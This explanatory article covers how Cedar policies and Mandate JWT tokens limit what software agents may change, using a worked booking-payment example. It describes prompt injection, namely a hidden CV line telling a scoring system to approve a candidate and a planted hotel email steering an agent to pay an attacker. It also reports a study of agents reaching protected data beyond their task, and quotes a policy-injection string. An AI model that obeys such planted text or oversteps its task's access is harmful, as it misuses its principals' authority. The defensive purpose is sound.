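# Cedar policies and signed mandate tokens for controlling what software agents may change

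## The problem: an agent with more authority than its task needs

Access control is the part of computer security that deals with who may read or change what. Authentication establishes who is making a request, for instance by checking a password or a cryptographic key. Authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks. Software agents, programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions, mostly pose a problem for authorisation. A travel company that runs an agent to handle bookings can usually tell that the agent is the one calling, but it is much harder to give the agent only enough authority to settle one customer's booking.

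An easy way to give an agent access is to hand it an existing credential, such as a staff login. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent then inherits everything the person could reach, but not the habits that kept the person to one record at a time. In the paper's example, an agent is meant to summarise the issues in a single engineering project, but its credential can read many projects. The server treats every request the agent makes as valid, including those unrelated to the job.

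Several recent designs put a program, the enforcement component, between the agent and the record it works on, the governed object. Before the agent can change a booking or a contract, the enforcement component checks a short-lived signed token that limits which object the agent may read or write. It then evaluates a policy written in Cedar, a language developed at Amazon. A policy is a rule that permits or forbids a class of requests. SOOS, a family of Internet-Drafts that includes Sato's *The Mandate JWT (MJWT) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), matches this description most closely. Internet-Drafts are working papers of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. They expire after six months at most, so SOOS is a proposal and not a standard.

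### Four parts of a request

A Cedar request has four parts. The principal is whoever is asking, the action is what they want to do, the resource is what they want to do it to, and the context is any other information about the request that may matter. When an agent pays for a booking, the agent is the principal, the payment is the action, the booking is the resource, and the amount and time of day are part of the context.

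Builders fill these slots differently. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, the documentation for a Cedar add-on to an agent toolkit, maps the human user to the principal and the tool's name to the action, and always puts the same value in the resource slot. A rule about one booking would then have to read the booking number from the context. Millstone and colleagues divide the request further, separating the arguments that the agent wrote from facts that a trusted system supplied. If a request gives a price of 240 euros, an AI model may have written that figure, but the balance still owed on the booking should come from a source the model cannot write to.

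Security engineers often use one component, the policy decision point, to decide whether an action is permitted, and another, the policy enforcement point, to enforce that decision. *A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw* (2026) gives a working demonstration of this split. It modifies OpenClaw, an agent framework, so that an enforcement point intercepts every tool call just before it runs, builds a request from it and sends that request to a decision point running Cedar. The tool runs only if the decision is a permit, and the agent itself contains no authorisation logic.

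The decision point only computes an answer, so the arrangement works only if every path to the data goes through the enforcement point. An agent with another route to the booking database can bypass Cedar. Millstone and colleagues point out that hiding a tool from the agent's menu doesn't close such a route if the tool still works when called.

Designers disagree about how much information a refusal should give the agent. In the OpenClaw demonstration, the agent gets the reason and sometimes a hint about what might be allowed, then replans. Millstone and colleagues return an opaque failure with no policy names or internal reasons. An explanation saves a well-behaved agent some guesswork, but it also helps an attacker who is steering the agent find the limits.

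### Permissions kept with the object, permissions carried by the agent

A system can store permissions with each object, in an access control list of who may do what to it, or give each program a set of capabilities, which are credentials that specify what the holder may do. The two look interchangeable on paper because, in a table with a row for every program and a column for every object, an access control list is a column and a program's set of capabilities is a row.

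*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the table hides the important differences between access control lists and capabilities. A program that relies on an access control list has to name the object it wants, and the system looks up the permission separately when the request arrives. A capability, in the pure form the paper favours, both identifies the object and carries the permission to use it. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) later proved in a formal model that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

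Miller and colleagues also note that somebody has to keep an access control list up to date, so in practice the lists name stable things like user accounts rather than individual running programs. An agent started for a single job therefore gets all of the account's permissions.

They call the resulting condition ambient authority, "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". For example, when a program opens a file on a Unix system, it names the file and the system checks whether the account may open it. The program never chooses which permission it is using. An agent running under a staff login has ambient authority over every booking that login can reach.

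### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example of this danger. It is based on events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given a compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

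The story is useful because it is hard to say which piece of code was wrong. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some users had legitimate reasons to send output there. Hardy argues that the compiler was acting on authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply another for the debugging output. A user with no authority over the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

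Capabilities make this mistake avoidable but don't rule it out. Miller and colleagues note that a program that tries every key it owns until one fits can be confused again. An agent would have the same problem if it held forty tokens and its library attached whichever one worked.

Hardy's compiler did the same thing every time, but text in the emails, web pages and documents that a language-model agent reads can change what it does next. This is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs and receives one with a hidden line telling it to approve the candidate. Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases by keeping commands separate from data. They can't do the same for a language model, because it predicts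 text from everything in its prompt without separating the two.

David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. The engineering advice holds even if that forecast is too gloomy. When an agent can call tools, the worst outcome of an injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them, so the builder should limit those tools with deterministic code outside the model. David C credits an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista for the rule of thumb that a model reading a party's text should have only that party's privileges.

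An agent can also overstep without an attacker, by pursuing its task across data it happens to reach. Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda measured how much an outside limit helps. They ran agents on four models against mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two products for tracking work, and compared prompted agents with and without a proxy that used Cedar. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change went through. They ran 3,621 trials. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% with prompts alone to 0.2% with the proxy. The drop was 41.2 percentage points when each cluster of trials had equal weight.

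Agents fulfilled 60.9% of tasks with the proxy and 79.1% without it, but the proxy raised the share of work that was both useful and safe by about 22 percentage points. The evaluation excluded production write controls, so the result is stronger evidence about limits on what an agent may read than about limits on payments.

### Signed tokens

A capability sent over a network needs protection against forgery, which a digital signature provides. The issuer signs the capability's text with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact text. The check fails if even one character has changed. The signature does not hide the text, so anyone who obtains the capability can read it.

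*JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines the usual container, the JSON Web Token. It holds a set of claims, each a name paired with a value. In the standard's example, the issuer is "joe", the token expires at 1300819380 (in seconds since the start of 1970, which is 22 March 2011), and a made-up claim called `is_root` is true. A signed token consists of a header that names the algorithm, then the claims, then the signature, separated by full stops. The encoded text looks like gibberish, but anyone can decode it.

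The standard reserves short names for common claims, including `iss` for the issuer, `sub` for the party the token is about, `aud` for the intended recipient, `exp` for the expiry time and `jti` for a unique identifier. All of these are optional in the base standard, so one can tell little about a system's security from its use of JSON Web Tokens without knowing which claims it requires. Jones and colleagues also let a recipient allow some leeway on expiry, usually no more than a few minutes, to account for differences between clocks. Two minutes of leeway hardly matters for a one-hour token, but it extends the life of a ten-minute token by a fifth.

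Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. With proof of possession, the token names a public key, and whoever presents it must show that they hold the matching private key, typically by signing new data. Sato requires this of every Mandate JWT, the token in the SOOS drafts, so a thief who copies the token out of a log file cannot use it. Proof of possession does not protect against prompt injection, since a misled agent still holds both the token and the key.

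Signed tokens also fall short of pure capabilities. Miller and colleagues classed SPKI, an older scheme of signed permission certificates, with physical keys because the holder can pass a copy to anyone. They concede that two common complaints about capabilities are true in a system of plain copyable keys: nobody can revoke the keys or control where they spread. A design built on signed tokens has to add ways to do both.

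Most websites and apps already use weaker tokens through OAuth, the framework that lets one application request access to a user's account at another. An OAuth token carries scopes, which are short strings such as "booking:write". That scope permits writing to bookings without specifying which one, so a token with it typically covers every booking the user can change. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) describes the same problem using a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant, which scopes cannot properly express. It replaces the string with a structured description that can hold an amount, a payee and the identifier of a specific resource.

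In the SOOS proposal, Sato argues that OAuth scopes cannot express authority over one specific object. That is a fair criticism of scopes, but the draft's section on why existing credentials fall short considers ordinary OAuth access tokens and leaves out the structured kind, which could name booking 17. However, Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to tell whether one structured request grants more than another, because each service defines its own fields. This makes it harder to check that an agent passing part of its authority to a second agent doesn't grant more than it has.

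### Booking 17

A hypothetical example makes the designs easier to compare. Booking 17 is waiting for payment, and an agent holds a token for this booking that expires ten minutes after issue. The agent is trying to pay 240 euros, under a limit of 250, which would move the booking from PAYMENT_PENDING to PAYMENT_PROCESSED. The agent may read the scan of the customer's passport attached to the booking but may not write to it.

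PAYMENT_PENDING and PAYMENT_PROCESSED are states in a finite state machine, a model in which an object is always in exactly one of a fixed list of states and can move between them only through declared state transitions. Many databases have a similar status column, but any program with write access can usually set it to any value. In *The Sovereign Object (SOV) for Agentic AI Systems*, Sato (2026) proposes a stricter rule for governed objects. Each type of object declares its states in advance, and the enforcement component must refuse a move to any state not on the list. Attachments such as the passport scan are kept apart from the core record, which may hold no personal data.

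Whether the payment should go ahead depends on what authority the agent was given and whether the change is acceptable now. The token records that somebody authorized this agent to take specific actions on booking 17 until a set time. The Cedar policy determines whether the change is acceptable, using the state of the booking and the facts of the request when it arrives.

A token alone can remain valid after the customer no longer wants the payment. If the customer cancels four minutes after a ten-minute token is issued, the token still authorizes the payment for another six minutes. A policy without a token is too general to limit an agent to one job. A rule that lets agents pay up to 250 euros on pending bookings applies to booking 18 as well as booking 17, and contains no record that anyone entrusted this agent with either. An administrator could write a separate rule for every job, but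 that would mean maintaining an access control list with a new entry every ten minutes. Because of this upkeep, administrators tend to grant access to whole accounts instead.

Suppose that a hotel's confirmation email contains planted instructions and the agent follows them. If it tries to pay for booking 18, the payment fails because the token doesn't cover that booking. If it tries to pay 900 euros, the limit blocks the payment. A second payment on booking 17 fails because the booking has already left PAYMENT_PENDING. But if the agent tries to pay the right amount, once, for the right booking, into the attacker's bank account, the token and state checks both succeed. The payment goes through unless someone has written a rule that compares the payee with the supplier on record, and has made sure that the enforcement component sends both values to Cedar.

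## How Cedar decides whether a state change is allowed

Programmers often write access rules straight into the application. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the language, uses TinyTodo, a made-up program for sharing to-do lists, as an example. Before returning a list, the program runs four nested tests, most of them starting with "not", to check whether the user is an administrator, the owner, a reader or an editor. Dropping one "not" can open lists to strangers, and an auditor has to read the code to find out who may read what. With Cedar, programmers write the rules separately from the application code, and the program makes a single call to an engine that decides whether this principal may take this action on this resource in this context.

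Cedar limits what policies can express so that it is easy to decide whether a state change is allowed. The language has no general loops, and policies can't read files, call a network, or change data. Every evaluation therefore finishes, the order of the policies doesn't affect the result, and the same inputs always produce the same answer.

Amazon released Cedar in May 2023. Branscombe (2026) reports in *Cedar* that Amazon Web Services has since donated it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body that hosts shared infrastructure software such as Kubernetes. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for running agents, is adopting Cedar. Raman (2026) writes in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that this is because software can compare Cedar policies with certainty and because the language is an open industry standard.

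### Entities and context

Cedar represents the agent, the payment and the booking as entities. Each entity has a type and an identifier, so booking 17 becomes `Booking::"17"`. An entity can also have attributes, which are named values such as the booking's state, and one or more parents. For example, a team is the parent of its members. An entity cannot be its own ancestor.

The expression `a in b` is true when `a` is `b` or when `b` is one of `a`'s ancestors. TinyTodo uses this to share lists. Each list has a team of readers, and when Andrew shares a list with the interns, the program makes the interns' team a child of that list's readers' team. Aaron, an intern, can then open the list even though no rule mentions him.

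The request's context is a plain record, not an entity. Cedar does not fetch the context or entity data itself. According to Cedar's language guide, the calling program has to supply the relevant entities, their attributes and their ancestors along with the request and the policies.

### The booking payment as two policies

The hypothetical payment of 240 euros on booking 17 needs a rule that lets payment agents settle pending bookings up to 250 euros. It also needs a rule against paying anyone except the supplier on record. In Cedar, the two rules could look like this:

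```
@id("pay-pending")
permit (
  principal in Team::"payment-agents",
  action == Action::"ProcessPayment",
  resource is Booking
)
when {
  resource.state == "PAYMENT_PENDING" &&
  context.amount <= 250
};

@id("supplier-only")
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"ProcessPayment",
  resource is Booking
)
unless { context.payee == resource.supplier };
```

Each policy begins with an effect, either `permit` or `forbid`. The scope, in parentheses, restricts the principals, actions and resources that the policy covers. A bare `principal` matches anyone. Optional conditions follow the scope in `when` and `unless` clauses. The `@id` lines are annotations, used here to name the policies, and don't affect the decision. The amounts are in whole euros because Cedar's ordinary numbers are integers, though the language also has a separate decimal type.

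The condition `resource is Booking` stops the rule from applying to other types of entity that have the same attributes. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post about mistakes in policy writing, describes a rule that lets people redeem a ticket if its `active` attribute is true. Alice's ticket is inactive, but her user account also has an `active` attribute, which is true, so the rule permits the request when she submits her account as the ticket. At the time, Cedar had no direct way to test an entity's type. Its version history dates the `is` operator to December 2023.

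### One decision, step by step

Suppose the agent, `Agent::"a7"`, belongs to the payment team, and the supplier of booking 17 is a hotel, `Supplier::"marina"`. A company may have thousands of policies, so the engine needs a quick way to find those that could apply.

Cutler and colleagues describe a method called slicing, which indexes each policy by the principal entity and the resource entity named in its scope, using "Any" where the scope names none. That puts `pay-pending` under the pair (payment-agents, Any) and `supplier-only` under (Any, Any). When a request arrives, the engine pairs the agent, each of its ancestors and "Any" with the booking, each of its ancestors and "Any", then looks up the policies under each pair. Agent a7 has one ancestor and booking 17 has none, so the engine looks up 3 × 2 = 6 pairs, however many policies the company has written. A rule that names booking 18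 is under a different pair, so the engine never evaluates it for this request.

The engine then checks the full scope of each selected policy, including the action. If the scope matches, it evaluates the conditions in order. According to Cedar's guide, a request satisfies a policy when the scope matches, every `when` clause is true and every `unless` clause is false.

Finally, the engine combines the results. If S is the set of policies that the request satisfies, the rule is:

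```
Allow   if S contains at least one permit and no forbid
Deny    otherwise
```

A single forbid in S therefore outweighs any number of permits, and a system with no policies at all denies everything.

For the ordinary payment, the enforcement component sends a state of PAYMENT_PENDING, an amount of 240 and `Supplier::"marina"` as the payee. Agent a7 is in the payment team, the action is ProcessPayment and the resource is a booking, so the scope of `pay-pending` matches. The state also matches and 240 is within the limit of 250, so the request satisfies the policy. The scope of `supplier-only` matches too, but its `unless` clause is true because the payee is the supplier, so the forbid doesn't apply. Cedar returns Allow because S contains one permit and no forbid.

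Now the agent repeats the payment after the booking has moved to PAYMENT_PROCESSED. The state comparison in `pay-pending` is false, so the policy is not in S. The `&&` operator stops at the first false value, so Cedar doesn't evaluate the amount comparison. The payee is still correct, so `supplier-only` is not in S either. Because S is empty, Cedar returns Deny.

If the agent instead tries to pay 900 euros while the booking is still pending, the state comparison succeeds but 900 exceeds 250. S is empty again, so Cedar returns Deny.

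Cedar returns identical responses to the repeated payment and the 900-euro payment. Each decision comes with diagnostics that include the identifiers of the policies that determined it, but that list is empty when a request satisfies no policy. A log of these two refusals would therefore not show whether the state or the amount caused each one. A builder who wants the log to show this can move the limit into a separate forbid, since Cedar lists the forbids that caused a denial. The supplier check already works this way. When the agent tries to pay the attacker's account, the payee differs from the supplier, so S contains both policies and Cedar returns Deny with `supplier-only` as the reason.

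### Where the booking's state comes from

After Cedar returns Allow, the booking stays in PAYMENT_PENDING until the enforcement component carries out the payment and writes the new state. Cedar doesn't store its past decisions, so it would allow the first request every time the component sent it with the same data. The repeated payment fails only because the component has recorded the new state and reads it again before sending Cedar another request.

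Two copies of an agent might try to pay for the same booking at the same moment. If the component reads PAYMENT_PENDING for both before it writes anything, Cedar correctly allows both, and the customer pays twice. The component has to prevent this, for instance by locking the booking during the check or by writing the new state only if the state is still PAYMENT_PENDING.

The table of legal next states is also kept outside Cedar. The policy `pay-pending` specifies the state from which a payment must start, but not the state that follows. The enforcement component must enforce that ProcessPayment ends in PAYMENT_PROCESSED and that, for example, a cancelled booking never returns to PAYMENT_PENDING. A policy writer could pass the requested next state in the context and write a rule for each legal pair of states, but the policies would then duplicate the table, and someone would have to keep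 the two copies consistent.

Designs differ in where they put the current state. In the policies above, it is an attribute of the booking. *OpenKedge* (2026), a design for controlling changes that agents make to infrastructure, puts it in the context, along with timing information and a trust score for the agent. One of its rules forbids an agent's update if a human operator changed the same entity within the last 3,600 seconds and the agent's score is below 0.8. Cedar can compare the elapsed time and the score with these thresholds, but the surrounding program has to calculate both values.

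The agent toolkit from Strands Agents does the same for call limits. It counts the successful calls to each tool, saves the counts with the agent's session, and passes the current count to Cedar, where a policy can require it to be below five. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) describe Cedar as "stateless by design" in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, and say this makes action ordering and persistent context harder to handle for agents working over many steps.

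A component also needs to know how much data to send. Booking 17 refers to its supplier, which might refer to a parent company, and so on. Cedar's level validation limits how many of these references a policy may follow. At level 1, policies may read attributes of the principal, the resource and any entity in the context, so a rule can read `resource.state`, but reading `resource.supplier.country` requires level 2. Once every policy has passed at a given level, the component can collect data to that depth and get the same answer as it would with the whole database.

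Correct rules don't help if an attacker can choose the facts Cedar uses. One Cloud Please gives an example involving JSON5, a widely used library for reading structured text. A program lets users supply some of the context but rejects input that sets `isAdmin`. Because of a flaw in the library, a user could hide the setting from that check inside a special key called `__proto__` and so influence what Cedar received. An agent that writes its own context could also influence Cedar's input, so the booking's state and supplier should come from the database.

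### When a policy hits an error

A condition can fail to produce true or false, most often because it reads a missing attribute. In Cedar, reading a missing attribute is an error. Some languages return a special empty value instead. Cutler and colleagues considered adding one to Cedar but decided against it because such values have caused so many bugs elsewhere.

When a policy fails with an error, Cedar skips it and decides as if it did not exist. The consequences depend on the policy's effect. A permit policy that errors fails closed. For example, if the enforcement component omits the amount, `pay-pending` fails with an error. No other policy permits the payment, so Cedar denies it.

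If the component omits the payee, Cedar skips `supplier-only` instead. The amount and state are fine, so `pay-pending` still applies and Cedar returns Allow, even though the payee is unknown. An error in a forbid policy can therefore let through a request that the policy was meant to block.

One Cloud Please describes a similar case. A permit lets anyone connect to any endpoint on a network, and a forbid blocks the administrators' endpoint unless `context.viaAdminNetwork` is true. The program that builds the context sets this value for calls from the administrators' network and omits it for all others. The forbid therefore fails with an error for the callers it should block, and Cedar allows their connections, reporting the error only in the diagnostics.

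Cedar's developers explain in its guide that they considered denying every request for which a policy produced an error, instead of skipping that policy. They decided against it because a mistake in a 101st policy might make an application that runs well with 100 start refusing everything. A program that needs stricter treatment can inspect the diagnostics and overrule an Allow. Skipping is still the only error mode in the engine's source code, which includes a comment that the team debated others.

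Several agent systems treat errors more strictly. Strands Agents denies the tool call whenever the Cedar engine reports an evaluation error, and Mondl and colleagues' harness also blocks the action on an error. Cerbos, another policy engine, added a strict mode in version 0.55.0 that turns errors in conditions into denials.

For payments, the stricter choice looks right. The developers have reason to worry about the 101st policy, but errors arise in conditions, which Cedar evaluates only after the scope has matched. A faulty rule about payments would therefore stop payments without affecting other requests. It would bring down the whole application only if its scope covered every request.

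However, a strict setting in the engine doesn't cover the code that gathers the facts. In the Strands toolkit, the builder chooses separately what happens if the function that supplies extra context crashes. By default, the toolkit passes the error up to the calling program. The builder can instead set it to deny the request, or to proceed with the tool call without a proper check.

### Testing for missing attributes

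The `has` operator asks whether an attribute is present and returns true or false without an error. It also returns false if the entity itself is missing from the data. A safer version of the payee rule is:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"ProcessPayment",
  resource is Booking
)
unless {
  context has payee &&
  context.payee == resource.supplier
};
```

If the payee is missing, the `has` test is false, so Cedar skips the rest of the `&&` expression and the whole `unless` clause is false. The `forbid` policy then applies, and Cedar denies the payment.

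Adding the test prevents the error, but a payment with no payee can still go through if the rule is reversed to forbid a payment `when { context has payee && context.payee != resource.supplier }`. This version behaves identically whenever a payee is present. Without one, the `when` clause is false, so the forbid doesn't apply and the payment is allowed as before. For a forbid of this kind, the safe form puts the acceptable case in the `unless` clause, so that anything unexpected is refused.

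### The schema and the validator

Policy writers don't have to find every missing `has` by reading. Cedar comes with a validator, which compares policies with a schema, a description of the entities and requests that the application will use. A schema for the booking payment might be:

```
entity Team;
entity Supplier;
entity Agent in [Team];
entity Booking {
  state: String,
  supplier: Supplier
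};
action ProcessPayment appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent],
  resource: [Booking],
  context: { amount: Long, payee?: Supplier }
};
```

The question mark makes the payee optional, and `Long` is Cedar's name for a whole number. With this schema, the validator would reject the original `supplier-only` policy because it reads an optional attribute without first checking that it is present. A tutorial for Cedar's command-line tool, reproduced on Rust Digger, deliberately includes a forbid policy with the same fault to show newcomers the validator rejecting it. If the application can always send a payee, a better remedy is to delete the question mark.

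The validator looks for such faults by checking each policy against every combination of principal type and resource type that the schema allows for each action. Within each condition, it tracks which optional attributes a `has` test has already shown to be present. In `context has payee && context.payee == resource.supplier`, the part after `&&` runs only if the test succeeded, so the validator accepts the use of `context.payee`.

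The validator also tracks which expressions are always true or always false. This lets it ignore code that could never run, which avoids false alarms when one policy covers several kinds of resource, and warn about policies that can never apply. Cedar's guide lists other mistakes it detects, including misspelt attributes and actions, and comparisons such as whether text is greater than a number.

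The validator would not catch a misspelt state under the schema above, because "PAYMENT_PENDNG" is still a valid string. A permit with that typo would never apply, so the mistake would fail closed, but a forbid with the same typo would never block anything. Cedar 4.3, which Cedar's version history dates to April 2025, added entity types with a fixed list of members. The schema can use such a type to list the booking's states so that the validator can catch the typo, but it would still not specify which moves between states are legal.

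Validation happens when someone writes or loads a policy. Cedar doesn't use the schema when it decides a request, unless the application calls separate functions to check the incoming data. The validator checks that policies follow the schema, but the application has to make sure its data does too. In the guide's example, a policy that treats an employee's job level as a number passes validation. The application then sends the word "admin" as the job level, the comparison fails with an error, and Cedar skips the policy.

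Later changes to the schema can cause the same trouble. If a developer renames `payee` to `beneficiary` in the payment code and nobody revalidates the old policies, the original `supplier-only` would fail on every request and Cedar would skip it. The version with the `has` test would refuse every payment, and somebody would notice the refusals.

A few errors remain possible even when the policies and data fit the schema. Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits and raises an error if a sum doesn't fit. If an agent supplied an enormous amount, Cedar could therefore skip a forbid that adds a fee to the amount and compares the total with 250. A bank would refuse that payment anyway, but a rule about quantities or loyalty points might have no second check. Errors can also occur if the application leaves out an entity that a policy needs, since the validator can't check in advance which entities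 the application will supply. Badly formed IP addresses and decimals can cause errors too if the validator isn't in its default strict mode.

### How fast Cedar is

An enforcement component calls Cedar before every change, so a slow engine would delay every action. Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, compared Cedar with two open-source alternatives. OpenFGA bases permissions on relationships between users and objects, and Rego is a more general policy language used by the Open Policy Agent system. The team wrote the same rules in all three languages for an application modelled on Google Drive, one modelled on GitHub, and TinyTodo.

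For each application and data size, the team generated 200 random data sets and 500 requests for each set, or 100,000 requests per measurement. They checked that the three engines gave the same answers. The timings cover only the decision itself, not reading the policies, loading the data or network traffic.

Averaged over all data sizes, Cedar's median time was between 28.7 and 35.2 times shorter than OpenFGA's, depending on the application, and between 42.8 and 80.8 times shorter than Rego's. The gap grew with the amount of data, as the median times for the Google Drive example show:

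| Engine | Smallest data set | Largest data set |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4.0 microseconds | 5.0 microseconds |
| OpenFGA | 89 microseconds | 219 microseconds |
| Rego | 76 microseconds | 676 microseconds |

The smallest test set had five each of users, groups, documents and folders, and the largest had fifty of each. At every size, Cedar decided 99% of requests in under 10 microseconds each. At the largest size, Rego decided 99% of requests within 1,933 microseconds each, and OpenFGA within 3,012.

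The comparison somewhat favours Cedar. OpenFGA's developers told the team that its in-memory storage is mainly for debugging and is unoptimised. All three applications also rely on membership inherited through several layers of groups, which Cedar handles directly but Rego policies must compute. Calculating the memberships beforehand greatly improves Rego's scaling, according to the paper, but moves part of the access logic out of the policy.

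A language model usually takes seconds to choose an agent's next action, so a delay of 5 or 676 microseconds is negligible. The benchmark excludes the time needed to fetch booking 17 from a database, which will probably be longer than either.

Cedar has templates, which are policies with blanks for the principal and the resource, so a program could fill one in to let agent a7 pay for booking 17 and nothing else. The team tested many such policies by giving each possible pair of principal and resource a 5% chance of having one. With slicing, Cedar made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average than when it evaluated every policy. Compared with a few general rules, the sliced templates were about 18% faster for the GitHub example and about 94% slower for Google Drive. A company could therefore give each agent job its own policy without slowing Cedar much, but it would still have to create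 and delete all those policies on time.

### What the proofs cover

The developers also wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Cutler and colleagues proved that a request is denied if it satisfies any forbid or satisfies no permit. They also proved that slicing never leaves out a policy that the request would have satisfied, and that a policy which passes the validator won't hit the errors the validator is meant to exclude, provided that the request and data fit the schema and every entity involved exists.

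Working on these proofs exposed several bugs in the design. The paper also describes a tool that translates policies into logical formulas so that software can compare whole policy sets. As of 2024, the team had proved the translation correct by hand and was still working on the Lean proof.

The engine that applications run is a separate Rust program, so the Lean proofs don't apply to it directly. The developers generate random policies, data and requests, run them through both the Rust engine and the Lean model, and compare the results. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes this combination of proof and testing as a verification-guided approach. The testing had uncovered nearly two dozen bugs by the time of the paper. Because random testing can miss a disagreement, it provides very strong evidence, but not proof, that the Rust engine matches the Lean model.

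All of this concerns whether Cedar applies the policies correctly as written. If someone sets a payment limit of 2500 euros when they meant 250, Cedar will allow a payment of 900 euros. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that tries to catch such mismatches by having language models write policies and checking them against reviewed requirements.

Cedar's security guidance leaves several other tasks to the surrounding program. Identifiers must be unique and never reused, because a policy that names `Booking::"17"` would also apply to a later booking with the same number. Programs that create policies at runtime should use templates instead of pasting text together. In the guide's example, a program inserts a user's input into the scope of a permit. An attacker enters `principal,action,resource); //`, which closes the brackets early and turns the remaining restrictions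 into a comment, so the policy permits everyone to do everything. If a program built a policy for each job from text written by an agent, an instruction planted in an email the agent read could produce the same result.

The enforcement component must also carry out exactly the request it checked. Cedar does not check that the 240 in the context matches the sum the component later sends to the bank. Cedar also does not authenticate anyone. If the component names `Agent::"a7"` as the principal, Cedar evaluates the policies for agent a7, regardless of who sent the request.

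## The Mandate JWT: a token for one object

The policy `pay-pending` lets any payment agent settle any pending booking, so something else has to tie agent a7 to booking 17. The SOOS drafts use the Mandate JWT for this, a JSON Web Token that gives one agent authority over one governed object on behalf of one named person. The agent presents the token with every change it requests. Sato calls the governed object a Sovereign Object, which is why many claim names and error codes contain "SO".

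### The standing of the drafts

Tom Sato of MyAuberge K.K., a company in Chino, Japan, wrote the SOOS drafts alone. Revision 04 of the token draft is dated 13 August 2026 and expires on 13 February 2027. Its header lists "Standards Track" as the intended status, but this is only Sato's aim. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) normally has to adopt a draft on that path first.

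Sato has offered the token to WIMSE, the IETF group that works on how running programs prove their identity to each other, and had a five-minute slot at its July 2026 meeting in Vienna. The chairs' slides, IETF's *Welcome and Chair Updates* (2026), list seven documents as the group's own, none of them from SOOS, and put the Mandate JWT among eight proposals for new work. The chairs also asked people with new ideas to help finish the existing documents first. The IETF minutes record no questions about the proposal and no move to adopt it, although a chair promised a call for adoption on a different draft, about authenticating AI agents. When Sato revised the related object draft in September, its file name still began with "draft-sato", where an adopted draft would have the working group's name.

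It is unclear how much of the design exists as software. In the slides for the Vienna talk, *Mandate JWT & Cross-Principal Transaction ID (XPID)*, Sato describes the system as "Already running" and says that a reference implementation exists. The slides don't link to any code, and there seems to be no public repository. In the object draft, Sato adds that the booking object has been operating at MyAuberge since early 2026. Outsiders can't check these claims without the code. The slides also refer to revision 02 of the token draft, and Sato has since tightened one of the verification steps.

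### A token for booking 17

The token below would let agent a7 pay for booking 17. The values are invented, but the claims follow revision 04.

```
Header:
{ "alg": "EdDSA", "kid": "hp-58-key-1" }

Claims:
{
  "iss": "hp-58",
  "sub": "wimse:agent:a7",
  "wid": "wimse:agent:a7",
  "aud": "sha256:7d1e9c40b2f6...",
  "jti": "01a2310c-0100-7c3e-9a41-5d0f6b2e8c17",
  "iat": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796119800,
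  "cnf": { "jwk": {
    "kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519",
    "x": "11qYAYKxCrfVS_7TyWQHOg7hcvPapiMlrwIaaPcHURo"
  } },
  "so_id": "01a22161-fe80-7000-8000-000000000017",
  "so_type_id": "example/paid-booking/1.0",
  "human_principal_id": "hp-58",
  "cedar_actions": ["ProcessPayment"],
  "permitted_states": ["PAYMENT_PENDING"],
  "permitted_phases": ["ACTIVE"],
  "mandate_ceiling": 2,
  "mission_ref": "5f0c2a9e-3b7d-4e61-9c58-1a2b3c4d5e6f",
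  "zone_b_read": true,
  "zone_b_write": false,
  "consent_scope": {
    "data_subject_id": "ps-4c19e7",
    "consent_reference": "consent-2026-1188",
    "consent_timestamp": "2026-11-28T09:05:00Z",
    "consenting_party": "SELF",
    "purpose_codes": ["BOOKING", "AI_AGENT_OPERATION"],
    "data_categories": ["identity_document"],
    "jurisdiction": "FR",
    "governing_law": "GDPR:2016:Art6",
    "expiry": "2027-01-31T00:00:00Z",
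    "sub_agent_scope": "NONE"
  },
  "sub_agent_scope": "NONE",
  "purpose_code": ["BOOKING", "AI_AGENT_OPERATION"]
}
```

The customer, `hp-58`, is both the issuer (`iss`) and the human principal, the person with authority over the booking. The issuer has to sign with Ed25519, a common signature method written as "EdDSA" in the header. Few customers keep a signing key, so Sato also lets an enforcement component issue the token if it has a record of the person's instruction. In that case, the issuer claim still has to contain the person's identifier, and the signature check uses the issuer's public key, but the draft doesn't make clear whose key that would be.

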